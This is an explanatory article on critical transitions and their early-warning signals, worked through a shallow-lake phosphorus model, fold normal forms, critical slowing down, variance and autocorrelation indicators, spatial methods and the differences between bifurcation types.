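# Critical transitions and their early-warning signals in ecosystems, the climate and AI training

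## How a gradual change in conditions can cause an abrupt shift

A critical transition is an abrupt shift of a system from one stable state to another, triggered by a small or gradual change in outside conditions. Ecologists developed the idea by studying lakes, pastures and insect outbreaks, and climate scientists later applied it to ocean currents and the Amazon rainforest. Researchers hope it can provide warning of a shift, because a system close to one should recover from disturbances differently from a system that is safe, and measurements may reveal the difference before the shift happens. Some researchers now look for similar signs in the training of AI models, where abilities can also appear suddenly.

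Shallow lakes are the standard example. A lake in farming country may receive more phosphorus from fertiliser and sewage every year and stay clear, with plants covering its bed. Then algae take over, the water turns green and the plants disappear. This happened in Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands, which covers about 3,300 hectares and averages 1.4 metres deep. Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues report in *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes* that the lake lost its plant-dominated state in the late 1960s, once phosphorus in the water had passed 0.20 milligrams per litre. The plants returned only after phosphorus had fallen much lower.

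*Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) gives a biological explanation for the long delay before the change. Each state maintains the conditions it depends on. In clear water, plants on the lake bed hold the sediment in place, take up nutrients, and give the tiny animals that graze on algae somewhere to hide from fish. This buffers the lake against extra nutrients, up to a point. In turbid water, too little light reaches the bed for plants to grow. Waves and feeding fish then stir up the bare mud, and fish eat the grazers that might otherwise clear the algae.

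### States, drivers and valleys

The state variable is the quantity whose abrupt change we want to explain, here the phosphorus in the lake's water. The control parameter, or driver, is an outside condition that changes slowly and alters the system's behaviour, here the phosphorus flowing in from the land. An equilibrium is a state in which the system stays unless disturbed. It is stable if the system returns to it after a small push, and unstable if even a tiny push makes the system move further away.

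The system is usually pictured as a ball on a hilly surface, where the ball's position from left to right is the amount of phosphorus in the water. The height of the surface at each point is the potential. Valley floors are stable equilibria and hilltops are unstable ones. The ball has no momentum and moves downhill at a speed equal to the slope. Nutrient input changes the shape of the surface rather than pushing the ball directly. A critical transition happens when the valley holding the ball flattens out and disappears.

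A surface like this can have two valleys only if the system has a positive feedback, a loop in which a change in the state variable causes more change in the same direction. Lakes have a strong one in their sediment. When algae die and sink, their decay uses up the oxygen near the bottom. Without oxygen, iron in the sediment releases phosphorus, which feeds more algae.

### A lake in one equation

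Carpenter, Ludwig and Brock (1999), in *Management of eutrophication for lakes subject to potentially irreversible change*, built this loop into a model with one state variable. Gromov and Upmann (2021), in *Dynamics and Economics of Shallow Lakes*, credit that paper with putting the subject on a well-defined mathematical footing. In the dimensionless form that Mäler, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2000), in *The Economics of Shallow Lakes*, use, the equation is

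dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²)

The left side is the rate at which x, the phosphorus in the water, changes. The first term, a, is the inflow from the land. The second, bx, is the loss, in proportion to x, of phosphorus that settles to the bottom, flows out, or ends up in organisms other than algae. The third term is recycling from the sediment. It follows an S-shaped curve that is close to zero when x is small, rises steeply in the middle, and levels off at 1 when x is large, because there is a limit to how fast the sediment can release phosphorus.

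Dimensionless quantities have no units. Here x = 1 is the phosphorus level at which recycling runs at half its maximum rate, and a = 0.05 is an inflow one twentieth of that maximum rate. This scaling lets one equation describe many lakes. Mäler and colleagues warn that estimates of the underlying quantities vary considerably from lake to lake, so the numbers below illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts for any real lake.

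An equilibrium is a value of x at which inflow plus recycling equals loss. On a graph, loss is a straight line, and recycling is an S-curve that the inflow a shifts upward. The line and the shifted curve can cross once or three times. With b = 0.52, the crossings are as follows.

| Inflow a | Clear state (stable) | Unstable equilibrium | Turbid state (stable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.75 | 1.16 |
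| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 1.31 |
| 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 1.42 |
| 0.0735 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 1.44 |
| 0.08 | none | none | 1.47 |

The second column shows a lake that starts clear. Its phosphorus rises by only 0.17 as the inflow more than doubles from 0.03 to 0.07, then increases sixfold when the inflow reaches 0.08. Before that jump, the phosphorus level alone would have given little cause for alarm.

The third column gives the unstable equilibrium, which is the hilltop between the valleys. Any push that carries the lake from the clear state past this point ends in the turbid state. The push needed is about 0.45 at an inflow of 0.05 and about 0.16 at 0.07. The potential for this equation is V(x) = ½bx² − (1 + a)x + arctan x, and dx/dt is minus its slope. In this potential, the hilltop's height above the clear state shrinks about eighteenfold between a = 0.05 and a = 0.07.

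### Finding the threshold

The clear state ends where the valley floor and the hilltop meet, and two conditions determine that point. The first is that the lake is at equilibrium, so the right side of the equation, which gives the net gain of phosphorus, equals zero. The second is that the slope of the right side with respect to x is also zero. The slope is negative at a stable equilibrium, because extra phosphorus leads to net loss and the lake drifts back, and positive at an unstable one, so it must be zero where the two merge.

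The slope condition reads b = 2x/(1 + x²)². The inflow a does not appear in it, so it can be solved for x alone. With b = 0.52 the lower solution is x ≈ 0.314. (There is an upper one, which marks where the turbid state ends when inflow falls again.) Putting x ≈ 0.314 into the equilibrium condition gives the inflow:

a = bx − x²/(1 + x²) ≈ 0.1631 − 0.0896 ≈ 0.0735

Above that inflow only the turbid equilibrium remains, and x climbs from about 0.31 to about 1.44. A bifurcation is a value of the control parameter at which equilibria appear, vanish or change stability. This one is a fold, or saddle-node, bifurcation, in which a stable and an unstable equilibrium meet and vanish.

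The same two steps with b = 0.6 give 0.1021, the figure Mäler and colleagues report. They also found that the best inflow for a community that values both farming and clean water, with a fair amount of weight on the water, was 0.1. That is about two percent below the inflow at which the lake collapses. On their assumptions, good management keeps the lake close to collapse, and they point out that a small mistake there could have serious consequences.

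Positive feedback can cause a jump only if recycling rises faster than loss over some range of x. The recycling curve is never steeper than 3√3/8, or about 0.65, so if b is larger than that, loss rises faster than recycling everywhere and the curves cross only once. Such a lake gets greener smoothly as inflow rises. Whether a given lake has a strong enough feedback to jump has to be measured.

The shift is abrupt compared with the slow change in conditions that caused it, and out of proportion to the last small increase in inflow, but it can still take time. Just past the threshold, x has to pass the point where the equilibrium used to be, and there it rises at a rate of only a − 0.0735. At an inflow of 0.08, that rate is 0.0065 per unit of time, while the whole climb is more than 1. A lake can therefore stay near its former clear state for some time after that equilibrium has disappeared.

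The jump also appears in a much larger ecosystem model, which suggests that it is not an artefact of reducing a lake to a single variable. In *Food-web stability signals critical transitions in temperate shallow lakes*, a full-scale simulation of a shallow lake has two stable states when phosphorus input is between 1.3 and 3.7 milligrams per square metre per day. The clear, plant-dominated state collapses abruptly at the upper limit.

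### The fold normal form

Near its threshold the lake equation simplifies. Write y for the distance of x from 0.314 and expand the right side in powers of y. The constant term is a − 0.0735. The term in y is zero, since that was the slope condition. The first term that depends on y is therefore the squared one, and its coefficient works out at about 0.53:

dy/dt ≈ (a − 0.0735) + 0.53y²

Two changes of scale tidy this up. Let m = 0.53 × (0.0735 − a), which measures how far the inflow still is from the threshold, and replace y by −0.53y. Calling the new state variable x again, as is customary, gives the fold normal form:

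dx/dt = m − x²

Here x is a rescaled distance from the fold instead of phosphorus, with its sign reversed so that x falls during a collapse. When m is positive, there is a stable equilibrium at √m and an unstable one at −√m. They approach each other as m shrinks and meet at m = 0. When m is negative, there is no equilibrium and x decreases without bound.

Barring special coincidences, the normal form describes any smooth system, not just a lake, close to the point where a slowly changing driver makes a stable equilibrium collide with an unstable one. A small push away from the stable equilibrium dies away at the recovery rate, k = 2√m, which falls to zero at the fold. The search for warning signals starts from that fact. The normal form describes only the loss of the old state. It has no second valley, so it can't show where the system will end up or how bad things will be there.

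### From catastrophe theory to critical transitions

The mathematics is older than its use in ecology. René Thom classified folds and related, more complicated structures in the 1960s under the name of catastrophe theory. Christopher Zeeman made the theory famous in the 1970s by applying it to a wide range of subjects, including whether a stressed dog will cower or attack. In 1977 the ecologist Robert May published a paper in *Nature* on ecosystems with more than one stable state, such as a pasture that collapses once grazing passes a threshold. *Nature* also published a critique that year by Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann, who argued that applied catastrophe theory relied on bad reasoning and exaggerated claims. The name fell out of favour, though critics accepted the mathematics of the fold and disputed only whether people had shown that the systems they wrote about contained one.

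Ecologists went on working with specific mechanisms. In 1978 Donald Ludwig, Dixon Jones and C. S. Holling modelled outbreaks of the spruce budworm, a forest pest. Gromov and Upmann note that the model closely resembles the later lake equation. The idea of abrupt shifts reached a wide audience in 2001, when Marten Scheffer, Stephen Carpenter and three colleagues published the review "Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems" in *Nature*. At the time, they thought such shifts usually came without early warning. In 2009 Scheffer, Carpenter and other colleagues published another review in *Nature*, on early-warning signals.

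The old objection has been raised again, this time against shallow lakes, the leading example of alternative states. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, collected summer averages from 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States. They first simulated data with and without alternative states to learn how to tell the two cases apart. If lakes have two alternative states, averaging over more years should separate them more clearly. The real data showed no such separation. Among the 99 lakes with five years of records, nutrient concentrations explained 71 percent of the variation in chlorophyll (a measure of algae) in single years and 84 percent in five-year averages, and the data points formed one continuous cloud.

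This is serious evidence against the idea that plants and algae are two rival states at the same nutrient level, but weaker evidence against the phosphorus model. Davidson and colleagues related algae to the nutrients in the water, and in the model it is the phosphorus in the water that jumps. If a lake's mud suddenly released its phosphorus, the lake would move far along their straight line without leaving it. Testing for that jump would require comparing the phosphorus flowing into each lake with the phosphorus then found in its water. Still, it is not settled that most shallow lakes have a fold.

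### What the standard theory assumes

The theory of early-warning signals assumes a fold and three further conditions. First, a single driver changes slowly enough for the system to settle before conditions have moved much. Second, the system is close to its equilibrium when it is measured. Third, random disturbances are small and brief, so each one is too weak to push the system into a different stable state and ends well before the system has recovered from it.

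Lakes don't fully fit any of these assumptions. Phosphorus builds up slowly in the mud and is in effect a second driver, so Cai, Xepapadeas and de Zeeuw (2025), in *Solving Nash Equilibria in Nonlinear Differential Games for Common-Pool Resources*, also study a version of the model with a separate equation for the phosphorus in the mud. Some floodplain lakes dry out and lose their fish so often that they are rarely near any equilibrium. The model also uses a single value of x for the whole lake. *Percolation-based precursors of transitions in extended systems* (2016) puts a version of it on a grid of 4,900 points, and the clear state still vanishes at a fold. But real lakes vary in depth, and plants disappear from the deep parts first, which can make the shift gradual instead of abrupt.

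A system can tip in three ways. In bifurcation-induced tipping, the driver slowly passes the value at which the equilibrium vanishes, as in the lake equation. In noise-induced tipping, a random disturbance pushes the system across the boundary between two stable states while its original equilibrium still exists. In rate-induced tipping, conditions change too fast for the system to follow its moving equilibrium, so it crosses that boundary even though the driver has not passed a threshold.

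## Critical slowing down and how it is measured

Because the recovery rate k falls to zero at a fold, a system approaching one takes increasingly long to recover from the same small push. This is called critical slowing down. It is useful as a warning because k can fall a long way while the state variable barely moves. In the lake model with b = 0.52, raising the inflow from 0.03 to 0.07 adds little phosphorus to the water but cuts the recovery rate from 0.39 to 0.10.

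### Deriving the signals

In the fold normal form, dx/dt = m − x², let u be a small displacement from the stable equilibrium at √m, so that x = √m + u. Then

du/dt = m − (√m + u)² = −2√m·u − u²

When u is small, u² is much smaller still, and dropping it changes little. This step is called linearisation, and it leaves

du/dt = −ku, with k = 2√m

The solution is exponential decay, u(t) = u(0)·exp(−kt). A displacement shrinks to 37 percent of its original size in a time 1/k, which is 0.5 time units when m = 1 and 2.5 time units when m = 0.04.

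Weather and other disturbances constantly push a lake, so researchers can observe critical slowing down without disturbing the lake themselves. The standard theory represents these disturbances as white noise of strength s, a stream of independent random kicks. The displacement u therefore never settles at zero, and the useful quantity is its variance V, the average of u².

Consider what happens to V over a very short time h. Recovery multiplies u by 1 − kh, which multiplies V by about 1 − 2kh. The new kicks add a variance of s²h. The net change in V is therefore (s² − 2kV)h, and V stops changing when the two effects balance:

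V = s²/(2k)

Lag-1 autocorrelation compares each measurement with the one before it. Suppose the measurements are Δt apart. A fraction exp(−kΔt) of the present displacement survives until the next measurement. The rest of the next value comes from kicks that arrive in between and have nothing to do with the present one. The correlation between the two is therefore

lag-1 autocorrelation = exp(−kΔt)

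Clarke, Huntingford and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions for skilful spatial and temporal tipping point early warning signals*, obtain the same two expressions for a slightly different model with a fold. The table applies them to the normal form, with measurements one time unit apart.

| Distance to fold m | Recovery rate k | Variance, as a multiple of s² | Lag-1 autocorrelation |
|---|---|---|---|
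| 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 2.50 | 0.82 |

As m falls from 1 to 0.04, the recovery rate drops from 2 to 0.4, the variance rises fivefold and the autocorrelation climbs from 0.14 to 0.67. The variance only doubles over the first three quarters of the distance to the fold.

The formula gives an infinite variance at m = 0, but no real system's variance becomes infinite. The unstable equilibrium is 2√m away from the stable one. Once typical fluctuations are nearly that large, the dropped u² term matters, and a series of random kicks can push the system past the unstable equilibrium.

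### Why variance and autocorrelation should rise together

Autocorrelation and variance both depend on the recovery rate k. Autocorrelation also depends on the sampling interval, which the researcher chooses, and variance also depends on the strength of the disturbances, which is usually unknown. If k falls while the disturbances stay the same, both statistics rise.

A rise in variance without a rise in autocorrelation suggests that the disturbances have become stronger. Doubling their size, s, quadruples the variance and leaves the autocorrelation unchanged. Partly for this reason, Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues (2012), in *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series*, recommend combining several indicators.

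A rise in autocorrelation without a rise in variance is harder to interpret. The recovery rate may have fallen while the disturbances weakened. If k drops from 2 to 0.4 and s² also drops to a fifth of its former value, the variance stays the same although the system is much closer to its threshold. Or the disturbances may have become longer-lasting while the system itself did not change. Dakos (2011), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, a thesis on these signals, also notes that a very sluggish system may respond less to fluctuations in its surroundings, which lowers the variance. In his tests on models, autocorrelation was more robust than variance.

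### How the idea became a warning signal

In 1984 the ecologist Christian Wissel showed that slowing down must occur in any continuous model approaching a fold. Hermann Held and Thomas Kleinen applied the idea to the climate in 2004. Because nobody can disturb the climate experimentally and time its recovery, they used the autocorrelation of its natural fluctuations instead. In 2006 Carpenter and Brock proposed rising variance as a signal.

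Critical slowing down is of little use as a warning unless it begins well before a collapse. In 2007 Egbert van Nes and Marten Scheffer reported that in several ecological models the recovery rate starts to fall far from the threshold and declines smoothly to zero. Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues, in *Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change* (2008), looked for rising autocorrelation in records of ancient climate shifts. In a 2009 review in *Nature*, Scheffer, Carpenter and others argued that similar signals might precede shifts in lakes, brains and financial markets, because the mathematics near a bifurcation is the same whatever the system is made of.

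### The standard procedure

Dakos and colleagues demonstrated the usual method on a simulated pasture that they knew would collapse. They raised the grazing rate steadily over 1,000 time steps, and the vegetation collapsed at about step 970.

The first step was to cut the record just before the collapse, because the jump itself would swamp everything else. The measurements also had to be evenly spaced, since autocorrelation has no clear meaning if the gaps between them vary.

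Dakos and colleagues then detrended the data. The vegetation was declining slowly as grazing increased, and a slow decline makes neighbouring measurements resemble each other whether or not the system is recovering more slowly. To remove the decline, they subtracted a smooth curve in which each point is a weighted average of the neighbouring data. The width of that averaging, called the bandwidth, was 10 percent of the record. The leftover values, or residuals, are estimates of u.

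They then calculated the autocorrelation within a moving window of 485 points, half the length of the record. The window covered points 1 to 485, then points 2 to 486, and so on to the end, giving one value at each position. They did the same for the standard deviation, the square root of the variance.

Kendall's τ measures how consistently the resulting series rises or falls. Across all pairs of values in the series, it is the share in which the later value is higher minus the share in which it is lower. A series that always rises scores 1, one that always falls scores −1, and one with no trend scores about 0. The autocorrelation of the residuals scored 0.944.

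A large τ can arise by chance even in a system whose recovery rate never changes, because neighbouring windows share 484 of their 485 points and the indicator therefore drifts smoothly up or down. To find out how often this happens, Dakos and colleagues fitted a null model to the residuals, using a simple linear process whose properties stay constant over time. They generated 1,000 artificial records from the model, ran the same analysis on each, and counted how many had a trend at least as strong as the real one.

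No more than about one artificial record in 1,000 showed a rise in autocorrelation as strong as the original record's, but 7.3 percent showed as strong a rise in standard deviation. At these settings, a researcher using the customary 5 percent cut-off would therefore have found no significant rise in variance before a collapse that was certain to happen. Dakos and colleagues point out that the conclusion also depends on the null model, and that it is not clear which process should represent "no approaching transition".

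### How the choices change the result

**Window length.** A short window holds few measurements, so its estimates are erratic, while a long one mixes measurements taken far from the threshold with those taken near it. Estimates also become less precise as the threshold approaches, because successive measurements become more alike and each adds less information. With 50 measurements taken one time unit apart, the typical error in an estimated variance is about 20 percent when k = 2 and about 32 percent when k = 0.4.

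In the pasture simulation, autocorrelation rose for every window between 25 and 75 percent of the record. Clarke and colleagues tested windows from 1 to 99 percent, and also varied the system's response time relative to the time over which conditions changed. They simulated thousands of records approaching a fold and thousands in which conditions stayed constant, then scored how well the trend in an indicator distinguished the two, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect. With the best window, both variance and autocorrelation worked as long as the response time was less than about a tenth of the time over which conditions changed. With a badly chosen window, that limit fell below a hundredth.

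The sampling interval Δt affects how much the autocorrelation, exp(−kΔt), rises as the recovery rate k falls. Suppose k falls from 2 to 0.4. With measurements one time unit apart, autocorrelation rises by 0.53, almost the largest rise any interval can give. With measurements ten units apart, it rises from about zero to 0.02, too little to notice. With measurements 0.01 units apart, it rises from 0.980 to 0.996, which is also easy to lose in the error of the estimate. Dakos and colleagues advise sampling at intervals shorter than the system's slowest recovery time. They note that many field programmes do the opposite, spacing out measurements to avoid autocorrelation because it is a nuisance in most other kinds of statistics.

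The expected variance does not depend on Δt, so a sparse record can still show it rising. Filling the gaps by interpolation is risky, because an interpolated point is an average of its neighbours and so resembles them even if the true value did not.

**Detrending.** If the smooth curve is too stiff, some of the slow drift remains in the residuals and raises the autocorrelation. If it is too flexible, it removes the slow fluctuations that grow as k falls. In the pasture simulation, some small bandwidths made the trend in standard deviation negative, although the pasture was heading for collapse.

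A researcher could find a signal by trying different window sizes and bandwidths until one appears. Dakos and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis over the whole range of both settings to see whether the trend survives. They also say that researchers should choose the settings based on what is known about the data, although the repeated analysis makes it easy to pick the pair with the strongest trend.

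### Other ways to see the slowing

The most direct method is to push the system and time its return. If the displacement decays as exp(−kt), its logarithm plotted against time is a straight line with slope −k, which does not depend on the strength of the background noise. A small push lowers the risk of causing the collapse the test is meant to predict, but it must still stand out from natural fluctuations. Dakos compared indicators in three models of drylands turning to desert and found that only recovery time after a push reliably signalled the shift. Such tests are impractical for most natural systems, although models suggest that disturbing a small patch may be enough in a large ecosystem.

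Another method uses the power spectrum, which measures how the variance divides between slow and fast fluctuations. For the linearised equation, the power at angular frequency ω is proportional to s²/(k² + ω²). When ω is much larger than k, the power hardly depends on the recovery rate. For the slowest fluctuations it is nearly proportional to s²/k², which grows 25-fold when k falls from 2 to 0.4. Researchers call this shift towards low frequencies reddening, because red is the low-frequency end of visible light. Dakos and colleagues describe taking the ratio of power at a low frequency to power at a high one. Stronger disturbances alone would not change this ratio, because s cancels.

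Skewness, a measure of how lopsided a distribution is, comes from the u² term that linearisation drops. At m = 0.04 the unstable equilibrium lies 0.4 below the stable one. A system displaced by 0.2 towards the unstable equilibrium returns at a speed of 0.04, while one displaced by 0.2 the other way returns at 0.12. The system therefore lingers on the side nearer the unstable equilibrium, and the distribution grows a longer tail there. Skewness rises or falls depending on which side that is. It is a weak indicator in practice. It moved in the expected direction before the pasture collapsed, but in 80 percent of the artificial records it moved at least as strongly in that direction. Dakos adds that stronger disturbances can also increase skewness, with no change in the driver.

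### When the noise has a memory of its own

All of these formulas assume white noise. Real disturbances often persist, as a wet month tends to follow a wet month. Let α stand for exp(−kΔt), the share of a displacement that survives until the next measurement, and let φ be the correlation between one disturbance and the next. The lag-1 autocorrelation of the system is then

(α + φ)/(1 + αφ)

With φ = 0, the lag-1 autocorrelation is α. With k = 2 and Δt = 1, α is 0.14, and disturbances with φ = 0.59 raise the measured autocorrelation to 0.67. White noise gives the same value when k has fallen to 0.4. A researcher who looked only at lag-1 autocorrelation could therefore mistake a change in the disturbances, such as the weather, for the approach of a threshold.

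The usual correction estimates the restoring rate, k, by regressing each change in the state variable on the variable's current displacement, while allowing the errors to be correlated from one step to the next. The fit estimates both the system's recovery rate and the persistence of the noise, using correlations at longer lags to separate them. In the example above, the correlation between measurements two steps apart would be 0.41 if persistent noise were responsible and 0.45 if slow recovery were. Because this difference is small, the method needs a long record.

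Even with unlimited data, the regression can recover the values of α and φ but not which value belongs to the system, because exchanging them leaves every correlation in the record unchanged. A slow system hit by short-lived disturbances can therefore produce a record statistically identical to that of a fast system hit by persistent ones. Telling the two apart takes outside information, such as a separate record of rainfall or temperature.

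### Using space instead of time

Often no long record exists, or conditions change too fast to use a moving window. Clarke and colleagues roughly estimate that the Amazon rainforest responds over 50 to 200 years, and they assume that the climate is changing over 50 years. The ratio of response time to climate change time is therefore between one and four, far above the ratio of about a tenth at which their indicators stopped working.

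Researchers can instead measure many places at once, for example from a satellite image, and calculate the variance across them. If the places are identical and fluctuate independently, each is a separate sample from the same distribution. The variance across them is then s²/(2k), as before, and a single snapshot is enough to estimate it.

Clarke and colleagues tested this by placing their fold model at ten points around a ring, linked so that neighbouring points tended to even out their differences. They calculated the variance across the points and a spatial autocorrelation, which measures how closely the pattern at one moment resembles the pattern a moment later. Without the links, the spatial indicators still had some skill when the system took about as long to respond as conditions took to change, a tenfold improvement on the indicators based on time. They also raised fewer false alarms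 when the system was moving away from the fold.

Spatial indicators work less well when places are linked. In a model of ten points arranged in a ring, the indicators had no skill once the correlation length, the distance over which fluctuations are related, was about as large as the ring. All ten points then rise and fall together, so a snapshot contains only one independent sample. The correlation length in this model is proportional to 1/√k and grows as the system approaches the threshold, so a system whose parts are moderately linked could lose its spatial signal when a warning is most needed.

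Dakos found in several ecosystem models that neighbouring patches became more alike well before the shift, and that this gave a better warning than time-series indicators, provided the patches differed enough from each other and were well enough connected. This likeness is usually measured with Moran's I, which multiplies each patch's deviation from the overall mean by its neighbour's, averages the products, and divides by the variance across all patches.

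Real places are rarely identical, however. Lakes in one region differ in depth, so their phosphorus levels differ even when all of them are safe. Masuda (2026), in *A theory of spatial early warning signals for tipping points*, proves that in networks of linked elements the expected variance across space is the sum of two parts, one from differences between the elements' equilibria and one from fluctuations around those equilibria. Near a fold, the first part stays finite but can change quickly in either direction. The second grows without limit only if the slowest pattern of fluctuation is uneven across the network, because fluctuations that move all elements equally don't change the differences between them. Skewness and Moran's I approach limits that depend on the network, so there is no general rule for whether they rise or fall.

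The effect can be large enough to reverse the signal. Bandara, Yu and Masuda (2026), in *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks*, simulated networks in which weakening links led to a collapse, and the variance across the network fell as the collapse approached. They corrected for this by subtracting each element's average value when the system was far from the threshold. Across 40 networks and ten ways of approaching a threshold, the corrected variance rose on average in all ten. In eight of them, the rise also steepened detectably in at least 34 of the 40 networks, and in the hardest one it did so in 24. The method still performed well when up to 80 percent of the elements were unobserved.

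These results come from simulations, and the method needs a baseline from a period when the system was safe, which a researcher who starts monitoring late may not have. The corrected variance also includes any differences in how far the elements' equilibria have moved since the baseline, so it does not measure only slowing down.

### Why a rising indicator does not give the distance to the threshold

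Kendall's τ measures how consistently an indicator rises, not how much. If autocorrelation rises at every step, τ is 1 whether it goes from 0.10 to 0.12 or from 0.1 to 0.9.

The level of the indicator is not much more help in judging how close a system is to the fold. Variance depends on the unknown strength of the disturbances. Autocorrelation depends on the sampling interval, so the value of 0.67 in the table corresponds to m = 0.04 only for measurements one time unit apart. At half that interval, the same system's autocorrelation would be 0.82. In theory, autocorrelation reaches 1 at the fold, but measurement error lowers the observed value, so a system may collapse while its measured autocorrelation is still well below 1.

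The theory does suggest a way to estimate the distance to the threshold. Since k = 2√m, the square of the recovery rate should fall in a straight line as the driver approaches the fold, and extending the line to zero should give the threshold. In the lake model, k is 0.389 at an inflow of 0.03 and 0.275 at 0.05. The line through their squares reaches zero at an inflow of 0.070, close to the true threshold of 0.0735. But this calculation uses exact values of k. If the estimate at 0.05 were 20 percent too high, the predicted threshold would be 0.101, and the lake would collapse long before reaching it. If the estimate were 20 percent too low, the predicted threshold would be 0.059.

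Errors of that size are normal with a moving window. The calculation also requires measurements of the driver. If only a record of the state variable exists, the researcher has to assume that the driver will keep changing at its present rate, and the forecast would be wrong if, for example, farmers cut their fertiliser use. Even a correct estimate of the threshold would not give the date of the shift, because a large enough disturbance can tip the system before it reaches the threshold. Dakos concludes that the signals are best read in relative terms, as a sign that the risk has risen.

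A falling recovery rate doesn't guarantee that a jump is coming. Van Nes and Scheffer found slowing down in models approaching a threshold where the state variable changes steeply but continuously, with no alternative stable state.

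## Which kinds of bifurcation give a warning

An equilibrium can lose its stability at a fold, transcritical, pitchfork or Hopf bifurcation. All four appear in models of nature, and the recovery rate k falls to zero at each of them. After some of these bifurcations the system jumps to a distant state, while after others it changes smoothly and retraces its path if the driver reverses.

### Normal forms and recovery rates

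In the table, m is the distance left to the threshold. It is positive while the old state is stable and falls to zero as the driver advances. A Hopf bifurcation needs two state variables, such as the numbers of predators and prey. In that case, r is the distance from equilibrium in the plane of these variables, and w is the speed at which the system circles the equilibrium, in radians per unit of time.

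| Bifurcation | Normal form | k before the threshold | Example | Change that follows | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | dx/dt = m − x² | 2√m | Clear lake turning turbid | Abrupt | No, the driver must go back well past the threshold |
| Transcritical | dx/dt = mx − x² | m | Grass grazed to extinction | Usually smooth | Yes, if some grass survives or returns |
| Pitchfork, supercritical | dx/dt = −mx − x³ | m | Ruler bowing sideways when pressed from both ends | Smooth | Yes |
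| Pitchfork, subcritical | dx/dt = −mx + x³ | m | Thin-walled can crumpling under a load | Abrupt | No |
| Hopf, supercritical | dr/dt = −mr − r³ | m | Predator and prey numbers starting to cycle | Smooth, from small oscillations | Yes |
| Hopf, subcritical | dr/dt = −mr + r³ | m | Squid nerve starting to fire repeatedly | Abrupt, to large oscillations | No |

In the transcritical form, equilibria at 0 and at m meet and exchange stability. Suppose x is the amount of grass in a pasture and m is the grass's growth rate minus the rate at which animals eat it. The stable amount of grass is m, which shrinks steadily as grazing increases. At the threshold it reaches zero, and bare ground becomes the stable state. The slope of mx − x² at x = m is −m, so k = m. In one model, honeybee colonies fail through the same bifurcation.

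A transcritical bifurcation can also be abrupt. In dx/dt = −mx + x², the stable state is x = 0 and the unstable one lies above it at x = m. When m falls to 0 the two meet, and any small increase in x then keeps growing. *Deep learning for early warning signals of tipping points* (Bury, Sujith and colleagues, 2021) uses a model of childhood vaccination that behaves this way, where x is the share of people opposed to the vaccine. When the perceived risk of vaccination passes a threshold, near-universal support collapses and the disease returns.

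Pitchfork bifurcations are rare in nature because they need symmetry. *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions* (Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues, 2013) includes a vegetation model with one. Plant biomass in the model has an equilibrium at 5 whatever the growth rate. When the growth rate passes 0.32, that equilibrium becomes unstable and two stable states branch off, one above it and one below. The model has this symmetry only because plants immigrate at a rate of 4, which exactly matches the loss to grazing at a biomass of 5. Any other immigration rate would remove the pitchfork.

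The supercritical and subcritical forms differ in the sign of the cubic term. In the supercritical forms, −x³ pushes the system back toward the old equilibrium, so the new states start there and move away gradually. The +x³ of the subcritical forms pushes the system outward, which creates an unstable state at a distance √m from the equilibrium before the threshold. This state gets closer as m falls, and at m = 0 no stable state remains nearby. Random disturbances may tip such a system before m reaches 0, because its typical fluctuation, s/√(2m), is as large as the distance to the unstable state once m has fallen to s/√2, which is about 0.07 when s = 0.1.

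Linearisation drops the cubic term, so the supercritical and subcritical forms have the same recovery rate, variance and autocorrelation as long as fluctuations are small. The usual signals therefore cannot distinguish a gradual change from an abrupt one.

Over the first three quarters of the distance to the threshold, k falls more slowly before a fold than before the other bifurcations, so variance only doubles before a fold but quadruples before the others. A pasture that is visibly thinning can therefore give a stronger signal than a lake that is about to shift abruptly.

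The difference also matters for forecasting the threshold. Near a fold, k² falls in a straight line, while near the other bifurcations k itself does. Suppose a researcher measures k exactly at the start and again a fifth of the way to the threshold, then extends a straight line through the two points to predict where it reaches zero. If the system is approaching a transcritical bifurcation and the researcher uses k², the predicted threshold is at 56 percent of the true distance. If it is approaching a fold and the researcher uses k, the predicted threshold is at 189 percent of the true distance, so the system collapses about halfway to the predicted point.

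The same scaling makes variance proportional to 1/√m before a fold and 1/m before the other bifurcations. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) describes a method that fits both this kind of power law and a straight line to the variance as the driver advances, and forecasts a threshold only if the power law fits better. The exponent might in principle reveal the type of bifurcation, but estimating it requires many precise measurements of variance.

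### The Hopf case

Predators and prey disturbed from a stable equilibrium often return to it in shrinking cycles. Prey become plentiful, predators multiply and eat them down, the predators starve, and the prey recover, with each swing smaller than the last. At a Hopf bifurcation the swings stop shrinking. If disturbances of equal strength hit both variables, the variance of each is still s²/(2k), but the autocorrelation acquires a factor for the rotation:

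lag-1 autocorrelation = exp(−kΔt)·cos(wΔt)

Before a bifurcation that starts oscillations, the autocorrelation between measurements τ days apart is approximately e^(−λτ)cos(ωτ), where λ is the recovery rate and ω is the angular frequency of the oscillations. The cosine can make autocorrelation fall as the threshold approaches. Suppose the cycles last 10 days and the recovery rate drops from 0.4 to 0.04 per day. With daily measurements, autocorrelation rises from 0.54 to 0.78. With measurements every 5 days, half a cycle apart, each peak is paired with a trough, and autocorrelation falls from −0.14 to −0.82. With measurements every 2.5 days, it stays at zero. In *Detecting and distinguishing tipping points using spectral early warning signals* (2020), Bury, Bauch and Anand used this formula to explain why earlier studies had disagreed about whether autocorrelation rises before oscillations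 begin, and they recommended calculating it at several lags.

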